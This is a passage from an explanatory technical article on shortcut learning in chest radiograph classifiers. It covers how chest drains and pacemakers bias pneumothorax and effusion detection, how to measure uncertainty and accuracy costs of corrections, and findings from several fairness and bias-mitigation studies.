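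To compute a confidence interval by resampling, the program should draw patients rather than images, because errors on two radiographs of the same person tend to be correlated, especially if the same drain appears in both. With 3.6 images per patient, as in ChestX-ray14, and a correlation of 0.5 between errors on the same patient, the correct interval is about 1.5 times as wide as the one obtained by drawing images.

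#### Repeating the training

The bootstrap measures uncertainty about one trained network. Training again with another random seed (the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the images) gives a different network, which may rely on drains more or less. André and colleagues distinguish evaluating a single network from evaluating a training method. A hospital that buys a finished classifier needs to know how that network performs, but a claim that a *method* reduces reliance on drains needs evidence from several trained networks, ideally with an interval that reflects variation across both bootstrap samples and seeds.

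The random seed seems to affect results more on shortcut tests than on ordinary ones. In *RadEdit*, the standard deviation across five runs of the CANDID classifier was 0.6 points on the ordinary test and 3.7 on the edited images. For the other model, it was 1.3 and 7.1. Networks with similar average scores can differ considerably on misaligned patients.

### Keeping the test set unused

Each time a developer checks a model on the test set and changes something in response, the test set becomes part of the training process. Suppose 30 versions of a classifier each have a true accuracy of 50% on misaligned patients, the same as guessing, and the test set has 25 such patients. If the versions make independent errors, the best of them will score about 70% on average, but it would average only 50% on new patients. Real versions share many errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

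Zhao and colleagues' agent ran the test only after it had chosen the final model, and was required to report a bad result without further tuning. Outside researchers can't always verify that developers followed such a procedure, which is one reason to value results from hospitals whose data the developers never had.

### Which technique did the work

Zhao and colleagues show that the combination was followed by a large drop in measured dependence on drains, but they don't show which part of it was responsible. That would take ablations, in which the developer retrains the model with one component left out at a time, and neither the paper nor its supplement has any. Balanced sampling alone might have achieved most of the improvement, as it did in the benchmark by Müller and Berens, where adding an adversary didn't help on effusion. Changes that the agent kept because they raised the validation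 score may also have contributed.

Ablations would have been feasible with 30 training runs, the same number the agent was allowed for developing the classifier. These runs would have covered six recipes with five seeds each: the full recipe, a version without any of the four techniques, and four versions that each lack one.

### Clinical verification

No prospective study of a classifier trained to rely less on devices appears to have been published, so all the evidence comes from stored images. The closest clinical studies excluded cases with drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded images with drains and reported AUROCs above 0.94. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* compared radiographs with CT scans taken a median of 52 minutes apart in patients with pneumothorax.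 Counting each side of the chest separately, it excluded 22 of 136 affected sides because doctors had inserted a drain in the time between the two images.

CT is a much better guide to the true diagnosis than labels extracted from reports, and excluding images with drains suits a test of screening. But such a study can't show how the software performs when a drain is present. Seah and colleagues tested a commercial classifier with and without drains, but also retrospectively.

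A prospective test could run the finished classifier silently on consecutive patients, record its scores before anyone inserts a drain, and establish the diagnosis by CT or follow-up. The six clinicians who tried Zhao and colleagues' system said that the models it builds need extensive external testing before clinical use.

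## Measuring the cost in accuracy

A classifier trained not to rely on support devices can score lower on ordinary test images even if it is just as good at detecting disease from its visible signs. Chest drains predict pneumothorax in those images, so a classifier that stops using them loses some correct answers along with the wrong ones. Developers need to distinguish this expected loss from a reduced ability to detect disease.

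### What ignoring the drain costs

Suppose the lungs in the worked example of 400 images show one visible sign of disease, which is right 70% of the time in each of the four groups. A classifier could follow the drain or follow the sign, with these accuracies:

| Rule | Original 400 images | Groups of equal size | Misaligned cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the drain | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Follow the sign | 70% | 70% | 70% |

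Switching from the drain to the sign lowers accuracy on the original images by 5 points, because the classifier now gets 90 of the 300 aligned images wrong and 70 of the 100 misaligned ones right. Its ability to read the lungs hasn't changed. In an emergency unit where nobody has a drain yet, a classifier that relies on the drain would miss every pneumothorax, while one that relies on the sign would find 70% of them.

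Even a classifier that used both cues perfectly would make the same predictions here as one that used only the drain. An undrained patient with the sign has odds of 1/3 × 7/3 = 7/9, a probability of 44%, which is below a 50% threshold.

If the sign is instead right 80% of the time, the same patient has odds of 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, a probability of 57%, and a drained patient without the sign has odds of 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, a probability of 43%. At a 50% threshold, the best rule already follows the sign and classifies 320 of the 400 images correctly. A corrected classifier would make the same decisions, so the correction does not reduce accuracy.

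In this example, the correction lowers accuracy only if the sign is less reliable than the drain, which predicts the disease correctly 75% of the time. With a stronger shortcut, the sign must be more reliable to avoid a loss. If 95% of diseased patients and 5% of healthy patients had a drain, replacing it with a sign that is correct 80% of the time would lower accuracy on ordinary images by 15 percentage points.

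AUROC can fall even when accuracy doesn't. With the 80% sign, the values are:

| Score based on | Original 400 images | Groups of equal size | Aligned | Misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign and drain | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Sign only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The correction lowers the ordinary AUROC by 0.08 but changes no decisions at the 50% threshold. Kina and Petersen saw aligned AUROC fall from 0.995 to 0.73 after recalibration, and much of that fall is probably an expected loss of this kind.

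Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved a general version for methods that remove information about an attribute from the features. They call removal effective if it takes out information that standard training would have kept, and harmless if the remaining features predict the label as well as the whole image does. Their proof assumes that standard training keeps only information that helps predict the label. Removal can then be effective only if the attribute helps predict the label beyond what the disease features provide. If the test images have the same distribution as the training images, the attribute helps there too, so effective removal can't also be harmless. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) restates the result.

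The proof is about information, so it is consistent with the 80% example, where the loss appears in the AUROC but not in the accuracy. Real networks also keep information that the task doesn't require, and a correction can sometimes remove it without reducing performance.

### Telling expected loss from damage

A correction can do harm in at least four ways, and each calls for its own measurement:

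| Damage | Measurement | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost disease features | AUROC among patients with a device, and among those without | It falls in either group |
| Fewer training images | Standard training on a random subset of the same size | AUROC within the device groups falls about as much as it did after the correction |
| Poorer calibration | Predicted and actual disease rates on group-balanced images | They differ more than before |
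| One group pays for another | Sensitivity and specificity with and without a device, at a fixed threshold | One improves while another gets worse |

**Lost features.** AUROC within a device group is useful because the drain can't affect the ranking there, so the expected loss of accuracy barely changes it. In the example, it is 0.80 both before and after the correction. The exception is when treated disease looks different from untreated disease. A classifier that uses the drain to interpret the lungs may then rank patients slightly better in both groups, and the correction would remove that advantage.

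In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, MMD seems to have damaged the model's ability to detect effusion, since AUROC fell even on the balanced test set, where sex and disease had no link. Oversampling raised AUROC by as much on the original test set as on the balanced one, but that doesn't show that balancing preserves accuracy on data that share the training bias. Performance on the two sets was closely matched, so sex probably did little to predict disease in either, and standard training gained no advantage from it that balancing could remove.

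**Calibration.** Scores are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the patients who score 80% have the disease. On the original 400 images, a corrected classifier can't be well calibrated within each drain group. It gives everyone with the 80% sign a score of 80%, but 57% of those without a drain and 92% of those with one have the disease. On group-balanced images, the share is 80% in both groups. A mismatch within drain groups is therefore expected on ordinary images and indicates a fault only on balanced ones.

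Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) give an example with patient sex in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* They removed half of the women with edema from CheXpert, then trained networks whose features revealed less about sex. AUROC for edema fell only from 0.84 to 0.83, but the calibration gap between men and women grew. The corrections needed to calibrate the two groups' scores had differed by 0.09 in log-odds. That difference rose to 0.80 when the method made men's and women's features similar overall, and to 0.58 when it did so within each disease class.

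Much of this rise may be expected. Men and women in CheXpert have edema about equally often, so removing half of the diseased women halves women's odds of disease. The error in log-odds of a classifier that ignored sex would then differ by about ln 2 ≈ 0.69 between the sexes. A hospital whose patients resembled the altered data would still get misleading scores, but the figures don't show that the networks became worse at recognizing edema.

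### Why AUROC needs a threshold beside it

AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks patients, but a hospital acts on whether a score crosses a threshold. With the 80% sign and a threshold of 60%, the two classifiers from the example behave very differently:

| Score based on | Sensitivity, drain | Sensitivity, no drain | Specificity, drain | Specificity, no drain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
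| Sign and drain | 80% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Sign only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The classifier with the higher ordinary AUROC detects none of the 50 untreated pneumothoraces, because its score for a patient with the sign but no drain is only 57%. The corrected classifier detects 40 of them but raises 30 more false alarms among the 150 healthy patients without a drain. The fall in AUROC from 0.88 to 0.80 would not reveal this trade-off, nor would the equal accuracy at a 50% threshold.

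Conversely, a shift in all the scores can change the errors but not the AUROC. Some networks are especially vulnerable to this. Sourget and colleagues found that three of their CLIP-based models, including MedCLIP, gave every image a probability of around 0.5. If a correction moved such scores by a few hundredths, a large share of the decisions could flip.

Developers should report sensitivity and specificity in each device group at a threshold chosen beforehand. They can also report sensitivity at a fixed specificity, such as 90%, adjusting the threshold to reach it. If sensitivity falls at the original threshold but not at 90% specificity, the scores have shifted and a new threshold may be enough. If it falls at both, the classifier has probably become worse at distinguishing diseased patients from healthy ones.

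These figures also show when a gain for one group comes with a loss for another. In *DeCoDEx*, for example, group DRO improved detection of effusions in patients without a device but caused more false alarms in healthy patients with one. The 55% sensitivity of Zhao and colleagues' corrected classifier for treated pneumothoraces is harder to judge, because missing these cases would matter little when screening untreated patients but a great deal in follow-up.

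### Two large studies of demographic groups

The largest studies of how much corrections reduce accuracy on chest radiographs concern age, sex and race. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared standard training with nine alternatives on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The networks learned to detect pneumothorax, fractures or the absence of any finding. Some methods, including group DRO and JTT, were designed to improve performance in the worst-performing group, and others, such as adversarial training and MMD, to equalize error rates between groups.

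None of the methods beat simple balancing for the worst group. Strengthening the penalties for unequal error rates closed the gaps between groups, but it also lowered AUROC and worsened calibration in every group. Any gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity. AUROC was measured separately within each group, so its fall looks like real damage rather than the expected loss from ignoring group membership.

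Wrong labels make it harder to measure how much a correction reduces accuracy. A radiologist checked 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the labeling software had marked as having no finding, and agreed with the software on only 64.1%. The labels were worst for the oldest patients, and the networks also performed worst on those patients. If a correction changes how a network scores images with wrong labels, the network's measured accuracy can move in the opposite direction from its true accuracy.

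In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether corrections still work at other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR with six methods, including resampling, group DRO and two kinds of adversarial training, and tested them on five other datasets. Their main measure of fairness was the difference between groups in how often the models missed disease.

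On MIMIC-CXR, models with standard training missed an enlarged heart at rates about 20 percentage points apart in the oldest and youngest patients. Several methods shrank gaps like this one while keeping AUROC about the same. But models with smaller gaps tended to be less evenly calibrated across groups, and for some diseases they also had worse average precision and F1 scores, which both depend on the share of flagged patients who are ill.

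Models with higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also had higher AUROC at other hospitals. Fairness often didn't carry over. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models with smaller fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger ones at other hospitals, and in 3 more the link was weak. Adversarial removal gave the smallest gaps at other hospitals on average. Among models with acceptable AUROC, choosing the one whose features contained the least information about the attribute also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR.

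#### How far this carries over to devices

Zhang and colleagues' finding that balancing is hard to beat applies only partly to support devices, because they balanced the demographic groups without balancing disease within them. For drains, balancing the device alone leaves the shortcut in place, so their comparison provides little evidence about balancing all four combinations of drain and disease.

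Drains are also much more closely tied to disease than demographic attributes usually are. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025) analyzed CheXpert images in which 15.4% of older patients and 10.3% of younger ones had an enlarged heart. Forcing full independence would therefore reduce accuracy far more with drains. The two groups' error rates would add up to at least 5 percentage points for these age groups and at least 50 for the drains in the worked example, and Parikh and colleagues note that all of this error can occur in one group. However, a classifier's accuracy on misaligned cases can improve more when it stops using a strong shortcut than when it stops using a weak one.

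Jones and colleagues tested adversarial removal over 660 training runs on chest radiographs, skin images and eye images. It never clearly helped when the training and test images had the same distribution. On unbiased test images, it helped mainly when the attribute was easy to recognize and changed how the disease looked. It helped little when the groups differed only in how common the disease was. Drains are fairly easy to recognize, but the difference in disease rates is a large part of the problem, so these results are mixed evidence on whether adversarial removal would help with drains.

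The warning about other hospitals probably applies to drains too, since hospitals differ in how readily doctors insert them and how soon they take another radiograph. A model with a small device gap at the hospital where it was trained may have a larger one elsewhere. The advice to choose the model from which the attribute is hardest to decode is less certain for drains, because a model can encode a drain without relying on it.

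### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Two of the recent benchmarks again concern demographic groups. Mottez and colleagues froze a network trained on CheXpert and replaced its final layer with boosted decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. This narrowed the gaps between groups while maintaining or improving overall performance. Adding active learning, which prioritizes uncertain or underrepresented images for training, reduced the gaps most on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

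Their rule for choosing settings subtracts the gaps for sex, age and race from overall performance, so a model that loses 3 points of performance but narrows the gaps by a total of 5 would score higher. Developers should watch for this trade, since part of the narrowing could come from doing worse on the better-served group.

*Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six strategies on ChestX-ray14. The spread of AUROC across age and sex groups didn't differ significantly between strategies, but the AUROC of the worst group did. Measuring the spread alone would have hidden how poorly the last-ranked strategy performed on its worst group.

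*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested a real device, the pacemaker, as a shortcut for pleural effusion in CheXpert. The presence or absence of a pacemaker matched that of effusion in 87.5% of the training images, more often in one sex than in the other. A model trained the standard way correctly classified 89.8% of validation images with the same bias but only 65.9% of test images without it. Predicting effusion from the pacemaker alone would give accuracies of 87.5% and 50%, respectively. A classifier that ignored pacemakers and was right 80% of the time on both sets would score almost 10 points lower than the standard model on the biased images but 14 points higher on the unbiased ones.

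Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and effusion improved AUROC on the unbiased images, as did group DRO with the same groups. The choice of groups mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Standard training had shown a clear gap between the sexes, but grouping by sex or its equivalent made results worse than standard training in 10 of 16 experiments across the study's four datasets and four methods.

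Balancing and group DRO lost little performance when up to 10% of the group labels were wrong. Beyond that, performance declined but stayed above that of standard training. This is encouraging for developers who rely on device pseudo-labels, but the study assigned errors at random, whereas a drain detector tends to miss the same kinds of drain.
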